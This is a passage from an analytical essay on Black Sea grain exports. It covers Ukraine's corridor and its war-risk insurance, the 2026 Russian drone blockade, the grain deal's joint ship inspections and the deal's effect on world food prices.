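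Ukraine made that risk credible with missiles and sea drones (uncrewed boats packed with explosives). Over one weekend in early August 2023, its sea drones crippled a Russian naval vessel and an oil tanker. Insurance Journal's *Ukraine Black Sea Attacks Signal Expanding War* (2023) noted that these attacks put Russia's exports through the Black Sea at risk for the first time. Russia sent most of its grain and 15 to 20 per cent of its oil exports that way. In September, Ukrainian missiles hit a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol, and then the headquarters of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia moved many of the fleet's larger ships east to Novorossiysk.

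Mine clearance came later and explains less of the corridor's early success. Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria agreed in January 2024 to hunt drifting mines together, but their patrols began only in July, after the corridor's busiest months. Until then, ships relied on Ukrainian guidance and some luck. In December 2023, a bulk carrier bound for a Danube port struck a mine, injuring two crew members.

Insurance was a harder problem, because few owners will send a ship into a war zone without it. Ordinary marine policies exclude losses from missiles, mines and seizure, so owners buy separate war-risk cover, usually for a single voyage and priced as a percentage of the ship's value. When the grain deal ended, Ascot, an insurer at Lloyd's of London, suspended its cover for Ukrainian grain cargoes.

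In November 2023 the Ukrainian government, the broker Marsh McLennan and insurers at Lloyd's launched the Unity insurance scheme. Two Ukrainian state-owned banks provided letters of credit, which are promises to pay, and a German bank confirmed them. Because the Ukrainian state carried part of the risk, the insurers could charge less. Each ship could get $50 million of cover for damage to the vessel and another $50 million for claims against its owner. The scheme covered only food cargoes at first, and expanded in March 2024 to all cargo except military goods.

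The tonnages support Kyiv's account of what happened next, although the available figures do not all count the same goods.

| Period | Million tonnes a month | Cargo counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grain deal, best month (October 2022) | 4.2 | All food |
| Grain deal, worst full month (May 2023) | 1.3 | All food |
| Grain deal, average | About 2.9 | All food |
| Ukrainian corridor, December 2023 | 4.8 | All food |
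| Ukrainian corridor, February 2024 | 5.2 | Farm goods |
| All Ukrainian ports, September 2025 | 2.1 | Grain |
| Black Sea ports, average from July 2025 to June 2026 | About 2.9 | Grain |

The last figure is an estimate, based on the 38 million tonnes of grain Ukraine exported that season and the roughly 90 per cent of exports that its Black Sea terminals normally handled. It roughly matches the deal's average, but the deal's total included sunflower oil and other foods, so the corridor was still carrying more grain than the deal had. Exports also depend on the size of the harvest, so the decline after early 2024 does not show that the corridor was failing. The corridor stayed open for nearly three years, compared with one year for the deal.

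### Why Russia mostly left the corridor alone

Russia never entirely stopped attacking. In November 2023 a Russian missile hit a cargo ship entering Pivdennyi and killed a harbour pilot. But *Reaping what they sow* (Epureanu and Mereminskaya, 2026), an article from the independent Russian outlet The Insider, reports that only seven vessels working in the corridor came under attack in all of 2024. Ukraine's port authority counted 36 strikes on ports that year.

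Kyiv says Russia could not do more. Russian warships had retreated, and cargo ships went from Ukrainian waters into those of NATO members, where an attack might widen the war. But Russia could reach the ports with missiles throughout this period, so it must also have held back to some extent.

Russia had reasons to tolerate the corridor. Several of the partners whose goodwill had mattered to Moscow in 2022 still depended on Ukrainian grain, as Crisis24, a security consultancy, pointed out before the blockade of 2026. Moscow also knew after August 2023 that Ukraine could hit ships serving Novorossiysk, which put Russia's own exports at risk. Both sides therefore had something to lose from a war on merchant shipping. If Russia did hold back for these reasons, the corridor worked partly because Russia tolerated it, even though nobody had signed anything.

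For two years these explanations were hard to tell apart because Ukraine kept the Russian fleet away and did relatively little to Russia's merchant shipping. Both conditions changed in 2025 and 2026.

### The blockade of 2026

Raids on ports in the Odesa region increased in the autumn of 2025. Epureanu and Mereminskaya cite the Ukrainian monitoring group BlackSeaNews, which recorded no more than 14 a month before October, then 16 in October, 29 in November and 36 in December. It counted at least 20 a month in the first months of 2026.

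Ukraine was meanwhile attacking tankers that carried Russian oil. TWZ, a military news site, reported that Putin responded in December by threatening to "cut Ukraine off from the sea". Soon afterwards a Russian drone hit the *Cenk-T*, a Turkish-owned cargo ship, at Chornomorsk. According to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, insurance rates for ships trading in the Black Sea rose by as much as 300 per cent in early December and doubled again in January.

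Then, in July 2026, Ukraine's drone forces began a systematic campaign against shipping around Crimea and in the Sea of Azov, the shallow inlet that connects Russia's southern grain region to the Black Sea. The Straits Times' *Ukrainian drones hunt Russian ships in Black Sea* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the drones hit more than 180 vessels and other targets at sea in three weeks. Ukraine aimed to cut off supplies to the Russian army in Crimea and make the occupation more expensive, but the attacks also obstructed Russia's grain trade, which used the same waters. Restrictions on shipping in the Sea of Azov took effect on 10 July.

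Two days later Russia attacked merchant ships at their berths in Odesa and Chornomorsk. Until then, foreign ships in port had been hit mainly as a side effect of strikes on the docks, according to an opinion piece by the military commentator Oleg Ivanov in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper. Ivanov first calls the new strikes a step towards a full naval blockade and not a reply to any particular attack, but later calls them a direct answer to Ukraine's attacks in the Sea of Azov. Both may be true, because Russian pressure on the ports had been building for nine months and the Azov campaign gave Moscow a reason to stop sparing the ships.

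On 19 July a Russian strike on a ship carrying maize off Odesa killed ten sailors. Within days, shipowners stopped sending vessels to Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Reuters' *Shipowners halt vessel calls for farm exports at Ukraine's Black Sea ports* (2026) reported that Ukraine's agriculture minister, Taras Vysotskyi, said his government had imposed no restrictions and the owners had made the decision themselves. Traders and analysts estimated that Ukraine had by then lost about a third of its grain export capacity at those ports. Most of the equipment was therefore still usable when the trade stopped, much as it had been in 2022.

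By the end of July the ports around Odesa had effectively stopped working. On 19 August, Reuters calculated in *Russia and Ukraine's Black Sea Grain Exports Grind to a Virtual Halt* (2026) that attacks had shut more than 97 per cent of the two countries' combined grain export capacity in the region. The only Russian grain terminal still officially open was a small one at Tuapse.

On 1 September, Putin denied that Russia was obstructing civilian shipping and said it had struck only a few vessels, all carrying weapons or ammunition. This is very hard to believe. Epureanu and Mereminskaya report more than 200 Russian attacks on merchant ships in the third quarter alone. A ship loaded with maize is also unlikely to be delivering weapons to Ukraine.

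#### What changed militarily

In 2022 Russia closed the ports with warships, which Ukraine learned to sink. By 2026 Russia could close the ports with drones launched from land. Ivanov himself writes that drones allow Russia to control the approaches without holding Snake Island.

Ukraine had built much of its defence against cheap drones around small, cheap interceptor drones that could catch Russia's propeller-driven Geran-2. Russia then began sending jet-powered models in large numbers. Tollast explains in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* that the interceptors have little hope of catching them. Ukrainian analysts had warned of the change in early 2025, but nobody acted.

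Tollast writes about air defence in general, but other reports connect the new drones to shipping. Russia's defence ministry named a guided model, the Geran-4 Seeker, in its account of the July strikes on Chornomorsk. *Black Sea grain war escalates* (Axe, 2026) reports that jet drones hit two more cargo ships in October, near Odesa and Mykolaiv. Russia had also begun using sea drones, the weapon that had helped Ukraine push back the Russian fleet.

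Geography then stopped protecting the route. In early October, drones and uncrewed boats began attacking ships off Romania and Bulgaria, including in those countries' exclusive economic zones, where they have rights over resources but not full sovereignty. Epureanu and Mereminskaya count at least ten damaged vessels there and more than 30 sailors dead or missing. NATO announced it would send additional forces and specialists to identify the weapons. Russia went further between 13 and 15 November, with its first large-scale attacks inside Romania's territorial waters, according to OSW's *Rocking the boat* (2026). In 2023, ships had treated those waters as the safe end of the journey.

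#### Whose attacks

Ukraine's supporters object to accounts that blame both countries equally. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls this a "false equivalence" and argues that Turkish appeals for both sides to show restraint obscure Russia's longer campaign against ports and ships.

That is fair for the autumn, when Russia carried out about 90 per cent of attacks on ships in the Black Sea, by Epureanu and Mereminskaya's account. It is less fair for July, when Ukraine's drone forces said they had hit 215 vessels and the Ukrainian government recorded 57 Russian attacks on civilian ships in its ports and corridor. Ukraine had a better military reason, since many of the ships it attacked were supplying an occupying army. But Ukraine was the first to make attacks on merchant shipping a daily event.

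The totals are uncertain. OSW's *Gra w statki* (2026), the Polish edition of its analysis, says both sides together hit 420 to 460 civilian vessels between July and mid-November. Ukraine's drone forces claimed 300 vessels by late September, which would exceed that total when added to Russia's 200 or more attacks. Some ships were probably hit twice, and Ukraine's count may include military vessels or failed strikes. Even OSW's lower figure is almost four times the number for the first half of the year.

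### What Ukraine can still export

Ukraine's grain exports fell by 75 per cent in the first two weeks of August, according to Gulf Times' *Ukraine’s farmers despair as Russia’s Black Sea blockade traps their harvest* (2026). The Irish Times' *Ukraine offers Russia truce in Black Sea as global food-supply fears mount* (2026) put the fall at 76 per cent.

Exporters then found some capacity on other routes. Rail and the Danube ports each carried about 45 per cent of the remaining exports, and trucks carried the rest. Ukraine shipped 810,000 tonnes of grain through its ports in September, down from 2.1 million a year earlier, according to Reuters figures cited in *Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports* (Good, 2026). Nearly all of that grain must have gone through the Danube ports. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that the ports around Odesa and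 Russia's southern ports together shipped less than 500,000 tonnes that month, down from 7.8 million, according to *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump* (Good, 2026).

Poland and Romania had declined to increase transit by early October, according to BlackSeaNews. Later that month Zelensky asked Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Hungary to let grain cross by land, Hungary's prime minister said in Türkiye Today's *Blocked in Black Sea, Ukraine asks neighbors to let grain transit overland* (2026). Ukraine was again seeking overland routes, which had been too small in 2022.

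From 1 July to 4 December 2026, Ukraine exported 8.46 million tonnes of grain, pulses and flour, 34 per cent less than the 12.87 million a year earlier, according to h.ua's *Експорт українського зерна за 5 місяців скоротився на 34,29%* (2026). This understates the current fall in exports, because the Black Sea ports were still working for most of July. BlackSeaNews reports exports of 187,000 tonnes of grain and pulses in the first four days of December, against 452,000 in the first five days of December 2025. The daily rate was therefore about half that of a year earlier, which matches Vysotskyi's August prediction of what Ukraine could export with its ports closed.

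Russia has lost more of its Black Sea trade but has better alternatives. In November, Novorossiysk shipped 281,000 tonnes of grain, about a tenth of what it shipped a year earlier, according to another BlackSeaNews report. Russia sent more than 1.6 million tonnes through its Baltic ports instead, nearly six times as much as the year before. Its total grain shipments by sea still fell by about 60 per cent.

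### Kyiv's argument after the blockade

Defenders of Kyiv's view can argue that military strength also explains 2026, because the sea closed when Russia's new drones overcame Ukraine's defences, just as it had opened when Ukraine's missiles outranged the Russian fleet. On this view, the remedy is better air defence, and a Russian signature would be no more reliable than it was in July 2023. Bociurkiw (2026), in *Odesa under attack*, argues that Moscow wants to make the city "functionally landlocked". If so, Russia would not keep a grain agreement for long.

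However, in July 2026 Ukraine was strong enough at sea to stop most of Russia's southern grain exports within weeks, and this did not protect its own. Each country could stop the other's shipping but could not keep its own safe, because drones are much better at scaring merchant ships away than at escorting them. Occasional successful attacks are enough to deter shipowners, who want to be nearly certain that their ships won't be hit.

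Each needed the other to hold back for that. This was also true of the corridor in 2024, but it was harder to notice while Russia was holding back. Ukraine seems to have accepted this in practice, since it reportedly offered Russia a truce at sea in August.

Russia's concern for its partners did little to restrain it. In late November, BlackSeaNews reported that Russian drones had struck Greek ships carrying grain to Turkey and Egypt, two of the countries whose goodwill had helped bring Moscow into the grain deal. Ukraine's threat to Russian exports may have done more to protect the corridor. If so, Ukraine gave up that protection when it carried out the threat, because Russia then had much less trade left to lose. The evidence is inconclusive because Russia began using new drones at about the same time.

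### Whether the grain deal made the corridor possible

Supporters of the deal instead reply to Kyiv that the corridor succeeded in 2023 because the deal had kept the ports, buyers and insurers in business for a year. Terminals had trained staff and working equipment. Importers had kept buying Ukrainian grain, and captains and underwriters could judge the risk from the record of about a thousand voyages.

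Insurance partly supports this argument. Marsh and Ascot had set up cover for grain cargoes within a week of the Istanbul signing, and Marsh later helped design Unity, so some of the experience carried over. But Ascot's cover depended on Russian consent and ended when Russia withdrew it. Ukraine had to put its own money at risk before insurers would offer affordable cover on the new route. The *Joseph Schulte* had not benefited from the deal either, because the deal did not cover container ships and the ship had stayed in Odesa throughout.

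The deal's larger contribution was probably to Ukraine's farmers. Vysotskyi warns that the harvest could fall from 62 million tonnes in 2026 to 30 million in 2027 if closed ports lead farmers to plant less, and he expects exports of only 24.6 million tonnes this season (Good 2026, *Black Sea Port Blockages Threaten Ukraine's Next Grain Crop*). He is a minister asking Europe for 1.1 billion euros towards transport costs, so his forecasts may be too pessimistic. But it is plausible that closed ports discourage planting, and the same would have applied in 2022, when farmers had full silos and even fewer ways to empty them.

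Without the deal, Ukraine's main ports would have stayed shut until it could push the Russian fleet back, which took until the late summer of 2023. By then farmers would have gone through two planting seasons without those ports, and the corridor would have had less grain to carry.

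## Whether joint inspection protected the grain trade or slowed it

Every ship that used the grain deal had to let Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors aboard twice, once on the way to Ukraine and once on the way back. The mediators needed these inspections to get Russia's consent. By early October 2022, the queue of ships off Istanbul had reached about 120. Ukraine came to regard the inspections as Russia's way of holding up Ukrainian exports, while Russia blamed the delays on Ukrainian officials and the UN.

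### One ship's passage

The JCC opened on 27 July 2022 in a building of Turkey's National Defence University, according to Azernews' *Turkish authorities to inspect grain carriers*. Turkey's defence ministry hosted it, and the UN ran the secretariat and convened the four delegations daily. In Richards' *The UN staff helping Ukraine feed the world*, Ismini Palla, the UN's spokeswoman there, says the three governments had sent people with military, naval and port experience. A rear admiral, Eduard Luik, led the Russians. The UN team had only five people in its first week and borrowed others from the UN's shipping agency, food programme and Office on Drugs and Crime. Amir Abdulla, a former deputy head of the food programme, led the team.

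Shipowners applied through Ukraine's port authorities. *Procedures for Merchant Vessels*, issued by the Joint Coordination Centre (JCC), required them to send details of the ship, crew and voyage at least 44 hours before the ship reached Istanbul. The Ukrainians forwarded each request to the JCC, which registered the ship only if all the parties agreed. Ukraine therefore decided which ships applied, and Russia could refuse any of them.

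The ship then anchored off Istanbul and waited for a joint team, which checked that its holds were empty and that nobody unauthorised was aboard. Russia needed this inbound inspection most, because it confirmed that the ship was not carrying weapons to Ukraine. The team reported to the JCC, which had to approve the ship before it could sail on.

From late August 2022, the route to the Ukrainian ports was 320 nautical miles long. Its northern part was the humanitarian corridor, whose main stretch was 111 nautical miles long and 3 wide. Ships could use the corridor only between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m., so that crews could watch for floating mines and gunners would not mistake a grain ship for something else. Each ship had a circular buffer zone with a radius of 10 nautical miles that moved with it, and no warship, military aircraft or drone could enter that zone. The buffer stopped at the edge of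 Ukraine's territorial waters.

The JCC had no patrol boats to enforce the buffer. It told each delegation which ships were moving, and each delegation informed its armed forces, then confirmed that they knew about the ship and had no objection. Ships also had to report their position every two hours, because automatic tracking worked badly in that part of the sea. By mid-June 2023, the JCC had recorded signal interruptions on more than 400 voyages and about 70 departures from the corridor, often small, according to a UN update (2023).

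Near the coast, a Ukrainian pilot came aboard and took the ship past the mines through a channel no more than 200 metres wide. Once the ship had loaded, Ukraine had to include it in a departure plan, which went to the JCC by noon on the day before departure. The JCC returned the approved plan by four that afternoon, and the ship then sailed back to Istanbul for its second inspection.

NPR's *Photos* (2022) gives a first-hand account of one of these outbound inspections, on 6 October 2022, aboard the *Tzarevich*, which was carrying 10,000 tonnes of sunflower meal. The inspectors climbed 40 feet up a swaying rope ladder. A Russian inspector checked the crew's passports against a list, then waded into the sunflower meal to take a sample while a UN inspector photographed him for the record. Russians and Ukrainians also searched the ballast tanks, the engine room and the crew's quarters. An inspection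 could take up to four hours. The *Tzarevich* was bound for Varna, on Bulgaria's Black Sea coast, so it had to sail past its destination to be inspected and then turn back.

Russia and Ukraine had refused to sign the same document, but their officials inspected ships together. NPR found the mood "professional and collegial", though it could not name, photograph or interview the Russian and Ukrainian inspectors on the record, because hardliners in both countries disliked the cooperation. Palla said the inspectors divided up the work and then decided together whether to clear the ship. A ship that failed had to fix the problem before it could continue. When the inspectors disagreed, the specialists from the UN drugs office tried to settle the matter on board. If the delegations in Istanbul still disagreed, they kept talking, because none of them could be outvoted.

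### What each side learned from the inspections

The July agreement let Turkey choose the harbours for inspection. Turkish waters were on the grain's route to market, and using them also solved a political problem, because Russia could inspect the ships there without entering Ukrainian ports or stopping ships at sea.

Russia learned who was on board the ships going to Ukraine and that the ships were empty. It also learned a lot about the trade. The JCC's form for departure plans has columns for each ship's owner, draught, berth, cargo, destination and time of joining the convoy. Russia did not need all of that to rule out weapons, although anyone following commercial ship-tracking could have worked out some of it. Ukraine got much less information in return. For each ship, it received confirmation that Russian forces knew the vessel was coming, but it had no right to inspect anything of Russia's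 because the deal did not cover exports from Russian ports.

The inspectors do not seem to have found any contraband. A UN official said in October 2022 that more than 740 joint inspections had found no unauthorised crew or cargo (TASS, *Joint Coordination Center identifies no unauthorized cargo under grain deal*). Nine days later, Nebenzia told the Security Council that Ukraine had tried to smuggle weapons in (The National, 2022). The accusation is hard to believe, because Russian inspectors had been checking the inbound ships and could have refused to clear any that carried weapons. The UN's updates from May to July 2023 describe stoppages, detours and lost signals, but no contraband.

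This clean record does not prove that the inspections deterred smugglers. Ukraine could bring in weapons across its land borders with friendly countries, so it had little reason to risk the grain trade by hiding them on grain ships. The inspections were useful mainly because they took away Russia's best excuse for stopping the ships.

The arrangements worked well at sea. By mid-June 2023, ships had made 1,940 voyages in and out, and crews had reported safety concerns to the JCC only four times. The problems arose while ships queued for inspection.

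### The record, month by month

The United Nations published the number of ships and the tonnage for each month of the deal, and reported the rate of inspections in its running updates. The average cargo in the last column is the tonnage divided by the number of ships.

| Month | Inspections a day | Loaded ships leaving Ukraine | Exports, million tonnes | Tonnes per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 63 | 1.57 | 25,000 |
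| September | 10.4 | 178 | 3.91 | 22,000 |
| October | 10.6 | 180 | 4.24 | 23,600 |
| November | 7.3 | 85 | 2.61 | 30,700 |
| December | 6.5 | 106 | 3.74 | 35,300 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 3.02 | 38,800 |
| February | 5.3 | 83 | 3.39 | 40,900 |
| March | 5.6 | 88 | 3.93 | 44,700 |
| April | 4.0 | 64 | 2.79 | 43,500 |
| May | 3.1 | 33 | 1.33 | 40,200 |
| June | 2.0 | 38 | 2.02 | 53,200 |
| July, to the 14th | 0.8 | 7 | 0.25 | 36,100 |

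Each round trip required two inspections, and over the whole year the average loaded ship carried about 33,000 tonnes. At 11 inspections a day, inspectors could therefore clear about 170 round trips in a 31-day month, enough for 5.6 million tonnes of grain. At 5 a day, they could clear about 78 trips, enough for a little over 2.5 million tonnes.

Ukraine exported 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022, well below the calculated 5.6 million. That month 180 loaded ships left, slightly more than the calculation allows, but they were small, with an average cargo of 23,600 tonnes.

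In the spring of 2023, Ukraine exported more than the number of inspections would suggest. The rate was below 5 inspections a day in every month from April to June, and only 2 a day in June. At 33,000 tonnes a ship, the 275 inspections in those three months would support about 4.5 million tonnes of exports, but Ukraine exported 6.1 million. Ships had become much larger, probably because a large ship needed no more inspections than a small one. Between October and March, the inspection rate had fallen by almost half, while exports fell by only 7 per cent.

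May was the exception, because its 97 inspections should have been enough for about 48 round trips, yet only 33 loaded ships left Ukraine. The inspectors cleared 57 outbound ships that month, so some of these must have loaded earlier. The UN (2023) reported that 26 loaded ships carrying almost 1.2 million tonnes were in Turkish waters on 8 May. Exports recovered somewhat in June, although the inspectors cleared only 22 inbound ships. The 38 ships that came out carried an average of 53,000 tonnes, and some had entered before June.

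Judging by the same figures, the slowdown reduced Ukraine's exports substantially, but probably by less than Kyiv claimed. In April 2023 Ukraine's infrastructure ministry said that Russian delays since November had reduced exports by 15 to 18 million tonnes, according to CFTS's *Russia again blocks ship inspections under grain agreement* (2023). The corridor carried about 18 million tonnes in that period. If the ministry was right, the ports would have shipped more than 6 million tonnes a month without the delays, which is more than they managed even in early 2024, when there were no Russian inspectors. At October's pace, Ukraine would have shipped about 5 million tonnes more than it did. At the best pace of the later Ukrainian corridor, it would have shipped about 10 million more.

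### Paperwork, staffing or obstruction

Some ships did arrive unprepared. The UN (2022) reported that the JCC had completed 503 inspections by 6 October 2022, and that more than 50 times a team could not finish at the first attempt because the ship was not ready. Many of the problems concerned fumigation. Grain cargoes are treated with phosphine, a poisonous gas that kills insects, and inspectors needed proof that the holds were safe to enter. Standard Club's *Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2022), a notice from a ship insurer, lists expired gas-testing tubes, missing log entries, mismatched crew lists and unopened ballast tanks. These failures affected only about one inspection in ten, so they cannot explain why the rate of inspections fell by four-fifths between October and June. Crews also presumably got better at the paperwork with practice.

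Staffing explains more, at least at first. The JCC had two inspection teams in August 2022, four in September and five by 24 October. By December it was down to three, and the International Chamber of Shipping's *Inspection challenges at Black Sea Grain Corridor* (2022) reported that 91 ships were waiting, some for over a month. Inspections fell roughly in line with the number of teams.

The inspection rate fell much faster in the spring of 2023. If three teams were working throughout, each completed almost two inspections a day in February but only one a day in May. The average inspection had lengthened from 2 hours 12 minutes to 3 hours 27 minutes, but a team could still have fitted two into a working day. Much of the time was lost on days when the delegations could not agree on a list of ships. The JCC inspected nothing on 11 April, on 7 and 8 May, or from 1 to 4 June, and inspections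 also stopped at other times in the second half of April. In late May, the number of teams dropped to two.

Russia's suspension the previous autumn had already shown that inspections could go much faster. Working without the Russians and Ukrainians, UN and Turkish inspectors inspected 46 outbound ships on 31 October 2022 and 36 on 1 November, according to the UN (2022). These inspections may have been less thorough, and outbound ships were less sensitive for Russia than inbound ones. Still, the pace was three or four times the usual rate, so a shortage of hours or boats cannot have limited the JCC.

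#### The autumn queue

Ukraine accused Russia of obstruction from the first autumn. In October 2022 the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine on the Delays* (2022) said that Russian inspectors had been dragging out their checks since 14 October, that more than 165 ships were stuck and that Ukraine had lost 3 million tonnes of exports. The evidence of obstruction is fairly weak. About 120 ships were already waiting a week before that date, and October was the best month of the deal for both inspections and exports. The October average seems to include 46 inspections carried out in one day without the Russians, but even with that day left out it is about 9.4 inspections a day, more than double the August rate. The queue grew mostly because shipowners wanted to send more ships than the JCC had teams to inspect.

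Russia also had a reasonable point about how the queue was counted. In its January 2023 *Press release on implementation of the Istanbul agreements*, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained of an "artificial accumulation" of ships that Ukrainian companies had chartered before they were registered. According to later UN figures, only eight of the 62 ships that Ukraine said were waiting to go in on 8 May 2023 had applications before the JCC.

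#### The fight over the list

So few ships had applied because Ukraine was holding applications back. From mid-March 2023, Russian representatives began registering some of the ships Ukraine proposed and passing over others, according to USM's *Inspection of ships in the JCC is blocked only by russia*, a report from the Ukrainian shipping press. Ukraine responded by withdrawing all its pending applications and submitting only the ships due for inspection the next day, so that the Russians would have nothing to choose from. USM's unnamed source was clearly on Ukraine's side, which makes the admission that Ukraine did this more believable.

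Russia's account of the dispute is surprisingly similar. Zakharova said that Russia had proposed adding ships bound for needy countries, particularly in Africa, and ships that had waited for more than a month. According to her account, carried by TASS, Ukraine rejected the idea, blocked registration and then stopped all inspections. She also accused Ukrainian officials of making shipowners pay bribes for a place in the queue. The charge is not absurd, since whoever controls scarce places in a queue can sell them. But Marine Link's *Russia Accuses Ukraine of Sabotaging Grain Deal with Bribery Scheme* (2023) noted that Moscow did not immediately provide any documents to support it.

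The two governments disagreed about who should set the order of the ships. Ukraine's terminals planned their berths and cargoes around that order, so letting Russia help set it would have given Russia some control over how Ukrainian ports were run. The JCC's published procedures support Ukraine's position. Under them, the Ukrainian authorities submit the plans, the JCC approves or rejects them, and no other delegation has the right to propose ships itself.

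The UN avoided taking sides over the stoppage of 11 April. It said "the parties" needed more time to agree on "operational priorities", in a statement quoted in BlackSeaNews' *The grain corridor in the Black Sea in April-May 2023* (2023). Russia was unhappy with this explanation and accused UN staff of refusing to draw up an inspection schedule. The US State Department blamed the Russian delegation for two stoppages in two weeks, according to Interfax's *U.S. concerned about Black Sea grain deal situation*.

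The timing fits deliberate pressure better than muddle. BlackSeaNews counted 16 days without an arrival at the Ukrainian ports between 1 April and 15 May. No ship arrived from 9 to 20 May, the longest gap since the deal began. Arrivals resumed on 21 May, three days after Russia confirmed that it would renew the deal. BlackSeaNews blames Russian inspectors for all of this, which leaves out Ukraine's refusals in April. But Ukraine was refusing to accept a change that Russia wanted in how the JCC chose ships, and Ukraine lost money every day without inspections. Russia had just published a list of demands that it could press harder while ships were waiting.

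### The exclusion of Pivdennyi

Russia was almost certainly responsible for one case of obstruction. From 29 April 2023 the JCC could not agree to register any ship for Pivdennyi, one of the deal's three ports. The UN (2023) announced on 1 June that Russia had told the JCC it would limit registrations for the port as long as it exported no ammonia. Pivdennyi had handled more than a third of the deal's exports with 27 per cent of the ships, so its ships were larger than average. Three loaded ships left the port in May and none in June.

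The Russian Foreign Ministry defended the decision. It pointed out that the July text mentioned ammonia, and said that 24,000 tonnes of Russian ammonia were still in storage at the port. On 25 May it asked why Ukrainian grain continued "to be successfully exported" while the ammonia was stuck. Ukraine's deputy infrastructure minister, Yuriy Vaskov, called the exclusion a gross violation (Polityuk, 2023, *Ukraine says Russia prevents Black Sea grain deal port operating*).

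Russia's complaint about the stored ammonia has some basis, since the text allows ammonia exports from that port. But the text doesn't make grain shipments depend on those exports, and it gives no party the right to close a port in retaliation. Closing the port let Russia withdraw from a third of the deal without giving notice under clause H. On 1 June Ukraine said that 50 ships were waiting to collect 2.4 million tonnes of food, some for more than three months, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine says Russia again hindering Black Sea grain export deal* (2023).

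### A veto on every ship

The UN said it did not simply demand more inspections because the deal ran on consensus and "all parties have to agree on the tempo of the operation", Global Issues reported. For each round trip, the delegations had to agree to register the ship, put it on the inspection plan, clear it to go in, approve its departure and clear it again on the way out. A refusal at any step delayed the ship. The delegations also had to agree to add inspection teams, the obvious way to shorten a queue.

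The deal renewed automatically unless a party objected, but each ship had to wait at anchor until every delegation in the JCC approved it. The July text set no minimum number of inspections and no deadline for approving a ship, so either side could prolong a deadlock for as long as it wanted. Ukraine sometimes used its veto too, but this delayed its own exports, while Russia lost nothing when a grain ship waited.

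Slowing the inspections also did Moscow less diplomatic harm than leaving the deal. Leaving would have been a public break, and it would have offended all the partners who wanted the deal to continue. A dispute in Istanbul over the order of the inspection list was hard for outsiders to follow, and the UN, which had to keep working with both delegations, usually described it as a disagreement between the parties. Russia could also adjust the pressure, letting a few more ships through when a renewal or a visit made that useful.

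Russia gave notice of its exit on 17 July 2023, but by then the exit hardly mattered to the flow of grain. The inspectors had cleared no inbound ships in the first two weeks of July. On 15 July, 29 applications were waiting for approval, and one last vessel, the *TQ Samsun*, was loading at Odesa.

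## Whether the deal lowered food prices, and for whom

The UN defended the grain deal mainly as a way to reduce world hunger. It argued that Ukrainian grain would lower food prices for all buyers, wherever the ships went. Putin replied that the ships went to rich countries and that the poorest got almost nothing. Both sides used largely the same shipping records, and much of their disagreement was about which countries to count as poor.

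### The fall in the price index

The UN's main evidence was the Food Price Index, which its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calculates each month from the international prices of cereals, vegetable oils, dairy products, meat and sugar. The index fell from 140.6 in July 2022, when the deal was signed, to 122.3 in June 2023. Over the same period the cereal index fell from 147.3 to 126.6. The UN's fact sheet, as UN News carried it, puts the fall in the overall index at 11.6 per cent, but the fall between its own figures is 13.0 per cent. According to UNRIC's *Indice FAO dei prezzi alimentari in calo a maggio*, the index for May was 124.3, which is 11.6 per cent below the July 2022 figure. Somebody probably updated the index for June but not the percentage, which understated the fall.

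The starting month matters more, because the index had peaked at almost 160 in March 2022. It lost about 19 points before the first ship sailed and 18 in the eleven months afterwards. The contrast is sharper for cereals, whose index fell 19.1 points in July 2022 alone, nearly as much as the 20.7 points it lost over the next eleven months.

Traders may have reacted to the deal before it was signed. Wheat prices fell by as much as 14.5 per cent in July 2022, and FAO's *Looming food access crisis remains, despite lower commodity price levels in July* (2022) attributed the fall partly to the agreement. FAO also cited the northern hemisphere harvests then under way, according to UkrAgroConsult's *FAO Food Price Index registered a steep drop in July*. In UNCTAD's *Tackling food and energy crises* (2022), Grynspan argued that the deal had begun to work before the signing because people expected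 it.

Grain markets do behave this way, since today's price depends on expected future supply. But the argument is hard to test, because any fall in prices from the spring onwards would be consistent with it. Maize futures (contracts to deliver grain later at a price agreed now) fell from 319 dollars a tonne on 17 May 2022 to 290 on 5 July. Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, lists several other reasons for the fall, including good planting conditions, the wheat harvest and a promising Brazilian maize crop. In May, the European Union had also opened its Solidarity Lanes, a set of road, rail and river routes for Ukrainian grain. Ukraine could export 1 to 2 million tonnes of grain a month through them, according to IFPRI, an international food policy research institute.

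Supplies from outside the deal helped keep prices falling while it was in force. FAO's *Benchmark for world food commodity prices fall in March* (2023) attributed the twelfth monthly fall in a row to ample supplies, weak demand from importers and the deal's extension. Russia contributed a lot of the supply. The US Department of Agriculture forecast that Russian wheat exports would rise by 36 per cent, or about 12 million tonnes, in one season, which is more than the 8.9 million tonnes of wheat shipped under the deal in total. *The Grain Initiative and the Black Sea Security* (Tuncel, 2023), an analysis from a Turkish think tank, reasonably argues that Russia's record exports were an important reason for the fall in prices.

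The index then rose by 1.3 per cent in July 2023, the month the deal ended. Sunflower oil, a major Ukrainian export, went up 15 per cent and wheat rose for the first time in nine months, according to UN News' *Black Sea deal collapse sparks rise in global food prices* (2023). Cereals as a whole still got slightly cheaper because maize was arriving from Argentina and Brazil. By December the index had fallen to 118.5 (FAO, 2024), below its level in the deal's last full month. But the Ukrainian corridor was by then carrying more grain than the deal had, so the fall doesn't show that Ukraine's grain had no effect on prices.

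### Studies that try to isolate the effect

To measure the deal's effect on prices, economists have to estimate what grain would have cost without it. Most look at how futures prices moved around the deal's main dates, a method called an event study.

Russia's suspension of October 2022 is the simplest case, because Russia left the deal and came back within five days, too soon for harvests or demand to change much. Wheat futures jumped 6 per cent on 31 October, the first trading day after the announcement, reaching as high as 8.93 dollars a bushel (Fortune, 2022). Maize gained only about 2 per cent. When Russia returned on 2 November, wheat fell 6.3 per cent. An analyst quoted in Fastmarkets' *Wheat futures tumble after Russia rejoins Black Sea grain corridor deal* could see no other reason for the fall.

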